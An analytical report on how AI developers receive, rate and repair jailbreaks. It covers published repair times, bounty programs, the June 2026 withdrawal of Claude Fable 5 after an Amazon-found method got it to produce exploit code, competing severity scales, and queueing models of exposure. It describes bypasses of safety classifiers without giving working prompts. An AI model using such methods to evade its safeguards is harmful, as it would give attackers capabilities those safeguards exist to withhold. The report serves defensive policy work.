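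Fast retraining may not help if detection is slow. Ming and colleagues compared their process with AdaptiveGuard, an earlier system that updates itself when prompts look unusual. For two of the six threats, the prompts looked ordinary, so AdaptiveGuard never started an update.

### Published repair times

The developers of the best-known models have published very few repair times. OpenAI reports that it fixed the attack on ChatGPT Agent within one business day of CAISI's report. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an outsider control the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. This doesn't show that OpenAI could fix a jailbreak for biological misuse in a day, because here the user was the victim and the attack relied partly on ordinary software flaws that programmers can correct in the code.

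OpenAI gives no such figure for misuse safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute began testing the company's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of GPT-5 that August. It sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and the two teams met roughly once a week. Depending on the case, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforced its policies, or retrained its classifiers. Toward the end of testing, developing a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably have got a real attacker banned. The safeguards evidently improved, but without dates for individual reports we can't tell how long a typical repair took.

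Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) also leaves out the dates. Government testers found weaknesses in the company's classifiers before and after release. Anthropic patched some of them directly. In response to one universal jailbreak, it restructured its safeguards to remove the underlying weakness, which presumably took much longer than a patch. An average repair time that combined the two kinds of fix would not describe either one well.

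Repairs made before release are even weaker evidence of how quickly developers fix jailbreaks, because a developer can delay a launch until the repairs are ready. Once a model is released, people can use a jailbreak they already have while the developer works on a fix. VentureBeat reports that 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attacks on ChatGPT Agent, that 16 of the attacks exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds, and that engineers deployed fixes before the launch.

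Sometimes nobody outside the company can confirm that a repair worked. After the UK institute found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times. The Decoder reports that a configuration problem then prevented the institute from testing the final version, and the public record still doesn't show how well it held up. For Fable 5, the dates of the government's order (June 12, 2026) and the model's return (July 1) are public, but Anthropic was dealing with export controls as well as a jailbreak during that time, so the dates don't show how long the jailbreak alone took to fix.

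#### What developers promise

Developers' promises about responding to jailbreaks are easier to find than data on how quickly they respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately "upon confirmation of severity," and it is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. The promise doesn't cover the time Anthropic takes to assess a jailbreak's severity, and it sets no deadline for a full fix. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI says that it reproduces, mitigates and retests reported jailbreaks, but it gives no time limit for any of these steps.

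When Anthropic finds flaws in other organizations' software, it aims to publish the details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and after 45 days for others. That policy generally doesn't apply to flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic.

### Where can a researcher report a jailbreak?

A jailbreak report can't lead to a fix if it never reaches the right people. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe three obstacles: many companies have no channel for reporting jailbreaks, most existing channels impose broad confidentiality, and developers grade the reports themselves. Both have direct experience, since Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. Their essay also argues for reforms that would benefit them.

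They found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with specific ways to report jailbreaks. Both offer bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must apply, be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any programs they have for reporting security flaws. Researchers may also worry about legal trouble, because trying to get harmful answers from a model breaks the developers' usage rules, and the usual protections for security researchers may not cover it.

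#### Confidentiality and grading

Confidentiality is useful because publishing a jailbreak before it is fixed would help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but object that the restrictions don't expire. Participants in Anthropic's bounty may not disclose even fixed jailbreaks without the company's consent, while researchers who report software flaws have traditionally agreed to stay silent for a few months. It is also unclear whether participants may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

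These agreements also limit what the public can learn about repair times. Participants know when they reported a jailbreak and may be able to tell when it stopped working, but they can't freely publish either date. The public record therefore consists largely of repairs that developers chose to describe, and developers have little reason to describe slow ones.

Developers usually handle low-rated jailbreak reports later, so grading affects how quickly jailbreaks are fixed. Under its bounty terms, Anthropic awards money at its sole discretion, using an internal rubric that rates how detailed and accurate the model's answers were. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies are tempted to rate jailbreaks as less severe than they are, since admitting to a universal jailbreak damages their reputation. In FAR.AI's experience, developers listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their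 own timetables and don't guarantee action.

Anthropic has been more open about jailbreaks that get a model to help with hacking. Its newer program for Fable 5 lets anyone submit one without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing. The program doesn't pay for submissions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like a similar program for other dangers. Anthropic's draft severity scale has five levels, from informational to critical, and staff may raise the calculated level but not lower it. An outsider could use the published criteria to challenge a rating, but Anthropic would still decide.

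#### Silence, and two explanations for it

Barton-Cooper sent the October 2025 report mentioned earlier to the email address SpaceXAI provides for reporting problems with its models. He included redacted screenshots showing step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. When he and Gleave published their essay the following August, he had received only an automated reply, so the wait for a human reply was at least nine months. The time to a fix is unknown, since SpaceXAI could have fixed the jailbreak without telling him.

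Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from acknowledging reports, because a written record could later help someone prove negligence. Legal scholars have raised this concern about AI developers in general. The essay offers no direct evidence that this fear explains SpaceXAI's silence, and outsiders could not tell whether the company was avoiding a written record or neglecting its inbox.

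Google has given a different reason for leaving jailbreaks out of its disclosure program, saying that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts." It directs users to the feedback tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and were able to flag a bad response but not describe the method that produced it. They also dispute that fixing jailbreaks requires such long-term efforts, because some techniques can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

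Each side is right about some jailbreaks. The experiment by Peng and colleagues and Sangfor's repairs both support the claim that a few examples can be enough to fix a jailbreak. But Anthropic had to restructure its safeguards after one universal jailbreak, and its severity scale allows a higher rating when a jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability and will take a long time to patch. Even a developer facing months of work could read a researcher's report right away and block the known examples in the meantime. Google's argument helps explain why some fixes are slow, but it is a weaker explanation for why researchers have nowhere to send a report.

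### The cost of a quick fix

The fastest fix is often a broad one that also blocks harmless requests. Suppose a service receives 50 million harmless requests a day, and a hurried update raises the share it wrongly blocks from 0.1% to 0.3% (invented figures). That adds 100,000 wrongly blocked requests a day, or 700,000 in total if a more precise fix takes another week.

Developers have accepted more false positives in recent releases. OpenAI says that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. It acknowledges that they hinder some legitimate users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 also flags harmless coding requests more often.

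Repairing a guard can sometimes reduce false alarms. Against one jailbreak technique that Ming and colleagues studied, Sangfor's original guard already caught 97% of the harmful prompts, but it also flagged 67% of harmless prompts written in the same style. After the repair, it caught 98% of the harmful prompts and flagged less than 2% of the harmless ones. Sangfor trains the guard on both harmful and harmless prompts in the new style so that it doesn't learn to treat the style itself as dangerous. Writing and checking both kinds takes about eight hours, and a developer in a hurry might skip this work.

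In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, the retrained guard blocked only slightly more harmless requests than it did before retraining. But its harmless training examples came from the same collection of conversations as the test requests, so the increase could be larger for a service whose users ask different things.

The developer has to record both the date when the first measure stops the jailbreak and the date when a refined version restores normal service. Legitimate users may face disruption until the second date.

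### When old jailbreaks return

A fixed jailbreak can start working again after the developer replaces the model or retrains a safeguard. The risk depends partly on where the developer made the fix. A separate classifier can stay in place when the main model changes, but the developer has to train each new model to refuse.

Newer models don't always refuse more reliably. OpenAI tests its models on difficult prompts without the surrounding classifiers. On prompts about gory content, GPT-5.2 avoided a prohibited answer 88% of the time, GPT-5.5 80% and GPT-5.6 Sol 71%. These prompts weren't jailbreaks, and OpenAI's models improved in some other categories. The experiments on 150 small models described earlier suggest that most strong jailbreaks still work after a change of model when the safety training stays the same.

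Old jailbreaks that work again on a new model are dangerous because people already know them, so attackers can use them on the day of release. Suppose a developer has fixed 40 jailbreaks, and each has an independent 5% chance of working on the next model (both figures are invented). The developer should expect two to return, and there is an 87% chance that at least one will. Rerunning the old jailbreaks before release would catch those that still work.

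Sangfor reruns its tests for earlier threats after every update. It scores the guard from 0 to 100 with a measure that penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms. If the score on any earlier threat has fallen by more than five points, the guard needs more training before release. The test compares each version only with the previous one, so a guard that lost four points on one threat in each of five updates would pass every time and end up 20 points worse. In practice this didn't happen. Ming and colleagues report that the guard scored 96.7 on the first jailbreak technique just after its repair and 96.2 five updates later. They attribute the stability to retraining each version from the same starting model on the examples kept from every earlier repair.

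### The data needed to estimate a repair rate

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreak reports, notify every affected company and publish how frequent and severe each model's jailbreaks are and how long they take to fix. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT's process, although developers can still choose not to take part.

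An average time to fix wouldn't be enough, because it omits the reports that are still open. Suppose a developer has received five reports (with invented times). It fixed three after 2, 5 and 9 days, and the others remain open after 30 and 60 days. The average for the completed repairs is 5.3 days. If repairs happen at a constant rate μ, the standard estimate counts the open reports too:

μ = repairs completed / total days that all reports have been open

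μ = 3/(2 + 5 + 9 + 30 + 60) ≈ 0.028 per day

This implies an average repair time of about 35 days, nearly seven times the average for completed repairs. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which doesn't assume a constant rate, puts the median at 9 days, compared with about 24 days under a constant rate. The difference suggests the developer fixes easy jailbreaks within days while hard ones stay unfixed for longer, though five reports are too few to be sure. An analyst could notice this difference only if the developer published the individual times.

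Each record would need the dates when the developer received the report, confirmed the jailbreak's severity, first blocked it, deployed the full fix on every copy of the model and finished testing variants. It should also include the date of the earliest known use, which narrows down when the jailbreak was discovered, and the date of any recurrence. Severity matters because developers presumably fix the worst jailbreaks first, so an average dominated by minor ones could hide how quickly they fix universal ones. The developer would also have to define "fixed", because companies may disagree on whether blocking 99% of attempts is enough, and changing the definition would change the repair rate.

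Estimates of the repair rate would remain rough for some time. If the rate is constant, ten completed repairs give a 95% confidence interval from about half the estimated rate to 1.7 times it. At present, there are too few published response times to check an assumption that developers respond within a month.

Developers could publish all these dates without describing any jailbreak. Listing an unfixed one might encourage attackers to look for it, so a company could reasonably wait a few months before publishing. It would then need to include every report that was open at the cutoff date, or the record would leave out the slowest repairs.

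## What happened when Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn over a reported jailbreak?

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, in one of the few jailbreak episodes for which the dates of most steps are public, some to the hour. These dates allow several estimates of how long the jailbreak was usable. Anthropic and the US government disagreed about whether the jailbreak was serious enough to count, so that question is harder to settle.

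### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was released to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was released only to a small group of organizations that use it to defend computer systems.

Shortly afterward, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's restrictions and posted screenshots of responses about hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic disputed the claim in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. It said that some of the responses hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information from public sources. It added that coaxing the model to continue after a refusal doesn't disable the separate classifiers.

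Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a different method. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials about it on the night of Thursday, June 11. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. An Anthropic source said that at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

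Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Export controls require a company to get a government license before it provides certain technology to foreigners. This directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

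On June 26, the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose a license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

### Was it a serious jailbreak?

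Lutnick's June 12 letter didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It did cite legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies as a law on emerging technologies and a rule meant to keep exports from reaching foreign military intelligence services. The law firm considered the risk from such services plausible given the models' reported hacking abilities, but said using these grounds to require licenses for every foreigner worldwide was unprecedented.

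*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports White House adviser David Sacks's account of the decision. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the administration and Anthropic had found the jailbreak, that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. In July, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026).

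Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and its results unremarkable. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that three less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration code.

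Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the researchers had made ordinary defensive requests and hadn't bypassed a guardrail. She also wrote that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defensive work. Kahn (2026) reports in *Fix this code* that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. The letter is weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, since Moussouris says her fellow signers hadn't read the paper.

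Anthropic and the administration were partly assessing different things. Anthropic looked at what the jailbreak had produced. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't comparable threats because they were less capable than Mythos, which suggests the official was concerned about what a jailbreak might eventually make possible. Moussouris says the researchers used code with flaws that were publicly known or that they had planted themselves. Results on such code are easy to check, but they can't show whether the method would help someone find flaws that only a Mythos-level model could detect. Anthropic says the method exposed no such ability, though its post gives no results from a test on harder code.

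Anthropic's later list of what Fable 5's classifiers should stop puts exploit development in a high-risk category, which counts against the mildest reading of the incident. By that list, the classifiers seemingly should have blocked the single demonstration, even though weaker models could write it too. But Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the government testing center, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Kessler had named CAISI as the body that assesses such risks. Strong safeguards can still have a gap, but CAISI's reported assessment makes it harder to argue that the Amazon finding revealed a general failure.

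### Several lengths for one window

An exposure window requires that someone who might misuse the jailbreak has it, and nobody has publicly established that any such person had this one. Nolan cites a Semafor report that US officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used it, but Semafor couldn't determine what evidence the officials had. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations. The window on the public model therefore lasted between zero and just under four days.

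Other choices of start and end measure different things.

| Start | End | Length | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release, June 9 | Access ends, June 12, about 10 p.m. | Under 4 days | Longest possible exposure of the public model |
| Amazon's call, June 11, night | Access ends | About a day | Government's response to the report |
| Demand to withdraw, June 12, 1 p.m. | Access ends | About 9 hours | Compliance with the demand |
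| Amazon's call | Return with new classifier, July 1 | About 20 days | Time to a deployed fix |
| Access ends | Return | 18 full days and parts of two others | Loss of legitimate use |

The 20 days may overstate Anthropic's repair time because of the negotiations over export controls. They could instead understate it, since Kahn notes that it was unclear when Amazon first contacted the company.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases and that the answers that get through have too little detail to help an attacker. It doesn't say how many cases it tried or how well the classifier handles variants. If the classifier blocked exactly 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, a person who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Whether the hazard ended on July 1 therefore depends partly on whether Anthropic is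 right that those answers are harmless.

### Switching off the model

Withdrawing a model ends its exposure to a jailbreak even if the developer doesn't understand how the jailbreak works. It also stops variants and jailbreaks the developer doesn't know about. A classifier update may miss some of these, as earlier experiments on repairs showed.

Withdrawing the model to stop misuse also took it away from everyone else, in this case hundreds of millions of people. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, according to Mayer Brown. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so each user lost the difference between Fable 5 and the next-best choice.

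Attackers could switch to other models too. Suppose legitimate users make 50 million requests a day, each worth one cent more on Fable 5 than on the alternative (invented figures). Withdrawal then costs $500,000 a day, and it is worthwhile only if it prevents more than $500,000 a day in harm that attackers couldn't do with other tools. If Anthropic was right about the Amazon method, that additional harm was close to zero. An official who thought the method might unlock Mythos-level hacking could reasonably estimate it to be far higher.

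The directive was poorly suited to stopping the jailbreak. It cut off every attacker only because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality. If the company had been able to, it could have kept serving Americans, and an American attacker could have kept using the method.

People also still know about a jailbreak after the model is withdrawn. Press reports described the Amazon method while Fable 5 was offline. If Anthropic had brought the model back unchanged, the method would have worked again, and far more people would have been able to use it than before.

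### Which bypass came first?

Someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards before the public could use it, if any response that a safeguard should have stopped counts as a bypass. On release day, Davies of the UK AI Security Institute wrote that he and a colleague had developed a jailbreak within hours of getting access, according to The Stack. The jailbreak got the model to give malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, it sometimes worked for several steps of a task in which the model used tools.

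On June 30, Anthropic said all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far were minor. That is hard to reconcile with Davies's description, unless Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak before release or judged that the answers gave an attacker little help. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines* claims the company already had eleven jailbreaks before the Amazon finding became news. 0DIN runs a bug bounty and benefits when jailbreaks seem common, so its count needs independent confirmation.

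As of June 30, nobody had reported a universal jailbreak, but the public had been able to search for one for less than four days, so the record was still censored. By the rule used earlier for clean tests, four days without a discovery rule out only rates above about 0.75 a day. The weeks offline add nothing to this record because the public couldn't search the model while it was switched off.

Fable 5's classifiers block some probably harmless requests out of caution, and this safety margin further complicates the count. Getting an answer to one of these requests counts as a minor jailbreak, though it wouldn't on a model that allowed the request. A wider margin therefore creates more opportunities for minor jailbreaks, so a developer could report more jailbreaks after making its safeguards stricter.

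### Two severity schemes

CNAS and Anthropic soon proposed ways to settle such arguments, each using four axes. CNAS published its proposal on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, and Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July.

| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous are the results? | Capability gain over existing tools | Unlocks |
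| How many tasks does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| Does it work over long tasks? | No separate axis | Depth |
| How much work does an attack take? | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| How many people can get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| What is the result? | One level, from CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Four judgments, with no formula to combine them |

Anthropic adds up the scores on its four axes to get a level, and describes each level as several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain score is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, or informational, however easy it is to use. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe software vulnerability. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every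 security scanner detects the flaw.

If Anthropic's account of its tests is right, the Amazon method would also be CJS-0. CNAS's scheme could be less reassuring. The method might rate low on what it unlocks, but it would rate high on diffusion once the press had described it, and CNAS doesn't specify which should matter more. Its proposal instead calls for a standing government process to reproduce a jailbreak, test it on other models and assess the risk. Possible responses range from a patch to identity checks to cutting off public access.

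Neither scheme would have ended the June dispute by itself, because someone would still have had to score capability gain, which the two sides disagreed about. A shared scale could have made the disagreement more specific by leading both sides to test the method on flaws that weaker models can't find.

### From one discovery rate to several

A severity scale divides the overall discovery rate into separate rates. If people find jailbreaks at a total rate λ and a share pₖ of them receive level k, the rate for that level is

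λₖ = pₖ × λ

If discoveries follow a Poisson process and their levels are independent of one another, the discoveries at each level follow their own Poisson process. Suppose people find four jailbreaks a month. This total and the shares below are invented.

| Level | Share | Discoveries per month | Chance of at least one this severe or worse in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJS-0 | 50% | 2.00 | Nearly 100% |
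| CJS-1 | 30% | 1.20 | Nearly 100% |
| CJS-2 | 15% | 0.60 | Nearly 100% |
| CJS-3 | 4% | 0.16 | 91% |
| CJS-4 | 1% | 0.04 | 38% |

The same deployment has a cumulative bypass probability of almost 100% or of 38%, depending on which CJS level counts as a bypass. Rating errors affect the rare levels most. If 2% of the jailbreaks rated CJS-0 belonged in CJS-3, the CJS-3 rate would rise by a quarter, from 0.16 to 0.20 jailbreaks a month.

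Each of CNAS's axes gives a separate breakdown. On universality, the same four jailbreaks a month might divide into 3 that work on a single prompt, 0.8 that work on many prompts in one subject and 0.2 that work across subjects (these figures are also invented). Combining axes soon leaves too little data in each category. CNAS describes three grades of universality, three of depth and four of diffusion, which makes 36 combinations even without considering unlocks. With 48 discoveries a year, most combinations would have one or none.

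A jailbreak's severity can also change after it is discovered. Publication raises its discoverability or diffusion, while better public tools reduce its capability gain. The number of CJS-3 jailbreaks in circulation can therefore grow in a month when nobody finds a new one. An analyst would need to know when each jailbreak was rated as well as when it was discovered.

### Changes after the return

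The new classifier raised extra false alarms on coding requests, the kind of problem Moussouris had predicted, though Anthropic didn't say how many. Moussouris titled her July 2 post "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders."

Anthropic later relaxed its safeguards on another subject, biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on August 7, says that an updated classifier reduced the number of biology requests diverted to a less capable model by about 85% in testing. The classifier still diverts requests in fields such as virology and toxicology, now to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but gives no figure for how many it misses. The update should also reduce the number of minor biology jailbreaks simply because it allows more harmless requests.

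Anthropic's new reporting program for Fable 5 accepts narrow jailbreaks, while the older bounty described in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is for universal ones, so a combined count of reports would mix very different levels of severity. In its two posts about the new program, Anthropic does not promise to publish how many reports it receives or how it rates them.

Later in 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework for use across companies. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four components, each scored from 0 to 3, that closely resemble the axes in Anthropic's draft. Capability gain again has the most influence and limits the effect of the other scores. A score of 3 on capability gain means the jailbroken model can carry out attacks about as well as one without safeguards. The Forum invited comments until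 December 21 and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime, so the industry still had no settled scale in December 2026.

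## How do discovery and repair combine into exposure?

The chance that a working bypass exists on a given day depends on how often people discover new ones and how long each one lasts. A single probability model can combine the two, provided the developer decides in advance which bypasses are severe enough to count. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes the Frontier Model Forum's framework as a way to rate attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards, so it could supply the cutoff for hacking but not for biology.

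### The number open at one moment

Let r(t) be the number of severe bypasses people discover per month at time t. Because this rate is per calendar month, it already includes search effort. Suppose discoveries follow a Poisson process and each bypass then stays open for a random time W, with mean w. For now, assume every discoverer might misuse what they find, so that W is the exposure window.

If people discover bypasses at a steady rate of r per month, they find rT bypasses in T months on average. Each stays open for w months, so their total open time is rTw months. Dividing by T gives an average of rw bypasses open at any moment.

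The actual number varies around that average. Queueing theorists study the same situation as the infinite-server queue, a service with so many staff that no customer ever waits. The number of customers present depends only on how often they arrive and how long each one's service takes. Here the bypasses are the customers, and each one leaves when it stops working. With a steady rate, the number open at a given moment has a Poisson distribution with mean rw, so

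P(at least one open) = 1 − exp(−rw)

To see why, consider a bypass that someone discovered at time u. It is still open at time t with probability P(W > t − u), whatever happens to the others. If each event in a Poisson process has its own independent chance of being counted, the number counted is also Poisson. Its mean is the sum of those chances over all past discoveries:

m(t) = ∫₋∞ᵗ r(u) × P(W > t − u) du

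*Overlap Times in the Infinite Server Queue* (2021) gives this formula along with several equivalent ones. When r is constant, the integral is r times the area under the survival curve of W. That area is w, the mean of W, so the integral depends on the distribution of W only through its mean.

Assuming unlimited staff is optimistic. If a single team repairs one bypass at a time, new ones wait while it is busy. With an rw of 0.3 and exponentially distributed repair times, an average of 0.43 bypasses would be open, compared with 0.3 under unlimited staff. Delays are worst when discoveries come quickly, as they may after a launch.

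Security researchers have used the same multiplication for software. McQueen et al. (2009), in *Empirical Estimates and Observations of 0Day Vulnerabilities*, estimated how many flaws were known to someone but not yet public on a given day. For 491 flaws, an average of 132 days passed between the report to the vendor and the public announcement. The researchers took the publication date of every flaw in a US government database, counted back a random lifespan for each, and estimated that there were about 2,500 such flaws on a typical day in 2006. Multiplying the average lifespan by the daily number of announcements gave similar results with much less work.

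Their estimate depended heavily on whether they counted a flaw's lifespan from its discovery or from its report. They knew the discovery dates of 15 other flaws, which had stayed secret for 256 days on average. Using those lifespans raised the estimate for 2006 to about 4,500. All 15 flaws came from one unnamed research group, so they may not have been typical.

*The Known Unknowns* (Frei, 2013) provides figures that can test the multiplication. Two companies that bought flaws from researchers disclosed 1,026 of them from 2010 to 2012, an average of 187 days after purchase. Multiplying the disclosure rate by the average delay gives 175 undisclosed flaws on any day, while Frei's direct count averaged 152. One possible reason for the gap is that the companies published purchase dates only at disclosure, so his count omits flaws that were still secret when he collected the data.

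### A year with two bad periods

In a hypothetical 12-month deployment, people discover 0.6 severe bypasses a month for the first two months because many users are trying the new model. The rate falls to 0.1 for the next eight months, then rises to 0.5 for the last two after someone invents a new way to search for bypasses. The window between discovery and repair lasts half a month on average.

| Period | Discoveries per month | Expected discoveries | Chance of at least one discovery | Chance that one is open at a given moment |
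|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 70% | 26% |
| Months 3–10 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 55% | 5% |
| Months 11–12 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 63% | 22% |
| Whole year | | 3.0 | 95% | 11% on average |

The chance of a discovery in the launch month is 45%. Over the year, the expected open time is 3.0 × 0.5 = 1.5 bypass-months, where a bypass-month is one bypass open for one month. Bypasses are sometimes open at the same time, so at least one is open for about 1.35 calendar months. Both figures include a little time after month 12, until the last bypasses are closed.

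If the developer repairs bypasses twice as fast, the expected open time falls to 0.75 bypass-months, and the chance that one is open at a given moment roughly halves in every period. The chance of at least one discovery during the year is still 95%, because repair begins only after discovery. If the developer instead strengthens its safeguards enough to halve the discovery rate, the expected open time also falls to 0.75 bypass-months, but the chance of at least one discovery during the year falls to 78%.

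Cumulative probability and exposure therefore measure different things. The 95% chance of at least one bypass this year matters to someone deciding whether to believe a promise that there will be none, but it is a poor guide to how much opportunity attackers get. If the developer closed every bypass within an hour, the probability would still be 95%, but the expected open time would be at most three hours a year. Whether that is enough to do damage depends on how long an attacker needs.

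A bypass-month also gives every day of a window the same weight. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) assigns each software flaw a daily hazard of exploitation that declines as the flaw ages, then adds up the hazards of all the flaws on a machine. At one recommended setting, the hazard on day 90 is about a tenth of the hazard on day 1. Weights that decline from day 1 might be wrong for a jailbreak, which can become more dangerous during its first weeks as more people obtain it.

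### After the rate changes

The percentages in the last column assume that the number of open bypasses has had time to settle. For exponentially distributed windows, *An Asymptotic Analysis of Queues with Delayed Information* (2017) notes that the mean follows a simple differential equation:

dm/dt = r(t) − m/w

*Staffing for many-server systems facing non-standard arrival processes* (2020) solves the case in which the arrival rate changes in steps, as the discovery rate does here. If no bypass is open at launch, the average number open reaches 0.26 after one month and 0.29 after two. Two weeks into the quiet period, the average is still 0.14, nearly three times the level at which it settles.

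When the discovery rate is changing, the number of open bypasses also depends on how much the windows vary in length. *The Physics of the Mt/G/∞ Queue* shows that more variation leaves fewer bypasses open while the rate is rising and more open after it has fallen. Here is the example with three kinds of window, all with a mean of half a month.

| Length of the windows | Chance that one is open at the end of month 2 | At the end of month 3 |
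|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 months | 26% | 5% |
| Exponentially distributed | 26% | 8% |
| 0.1 months for 90% of bypasses, 4.1 months for the rest | 16% | 13% |

The last row may be the most realistic, because repair times vary so much. In that row, a few bypasses from the launch period that are slow to be repaired account for most of the risk a month later.

A deadline would help most when the windows are uneven. The hypothetical developer in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues has a one-month "grace period" to respond to rising risk, after which it may restrict access to the model. If every window had to close within a month of opening, the average would fall by 14% for the exponential windows and by 62% for the uneven ones. In practice the month would begin only when the developer noticed the problem, so the reductions would be smaller.

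### When the assumptions fail

The next table changes one assumption at a time. All the numbers are invented, and open time includes any that falls after the year ends.

| Change to the example | Chance of at least one discovery in the year | Expected open time (bypass-months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 1.5 |
| Bypasses arrive in groups of three, with the same yearly total | 63% | 1.5 |
| Well-meaning people rediscover and report some bypasses | 95% | 1.2 |
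| One fix in five fails and takes as long again to redo | 95% | 1.9 |
| Attackers withhold a tenth of the bypasses, which last a year on average | 95% | 5.0 |
| A new model replaces the old one after six months and has its own bad launch period | 98% | 2.0 |

A shared cause, such as a faulty update or a new search method, can open several bypasses at once. For a given yearly total, bypasses then open on fewer separate occasions, so more years pass without any. *On the Distributions of Infinite Server Queues with Batch Arrivals* (2018) derives the mean and variance for arrivals in groups. If bypasses open in groups of three and stay open for exponentially distributed times, the average number open is unchanged but the variance of that number doubles. During the launch period, the chance that at least one is open at a given moment falls from 26% to 17%, but when one is open, others often are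 too. If the shared cause adds bypasses to the yearly total instead of regrouping them, every figure rises.

If an honest researcher independently finds a bypass that an attacker already has, the researcher's report can close the exposure window early. In the table, these reports reduce the average window from 0.5 to 0.4 months. If the researcher finds the bypass first, a window opens only if an attacker rediscovers it before the fix. The example therefore overstates exposure, because it treats every discoverer as a possible attacker. Duplicate reports can also inflate the discovery rate if an analyst counts each one as a new bypass. Herr and colleagues found a rediscovery rate of 2.4% for OpenSSL, far below Android's, so a developer would need to measure its own rate.

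**Incomplete fixes.** When a fix fails, the window stays open even though the record shows it as closed. If a fraction q of fixes fail and each new attempt takes as long as the last, the average window grows from w to w/(1 − q). Software patches can fail too. CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*, the US cybersecurity agency's list of flaws that attackers have used, calls the original patch for one flaw in the Apache web server "insufficient" and refers readers to a second entry. An analyst who counted such entries as separate flaws would get the open time right but overstate the number of independent discoveries. In the example, this mistake would raise the calculated yearly chance from 95% to 98%.

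Withheld jailbreaks have by far the largest effect on open time. They average only 0.3 a year, but at 12 months each they add 3.6 bypass-months. An analyst who knew only about the other bypasses would get the yearly chance nearly right, at 93%, but would calculate an open time of 1.35 bypass-months, little more than a quarter of the true figure. The holders may do no harm for most of that time, but they could start whenever they choose.

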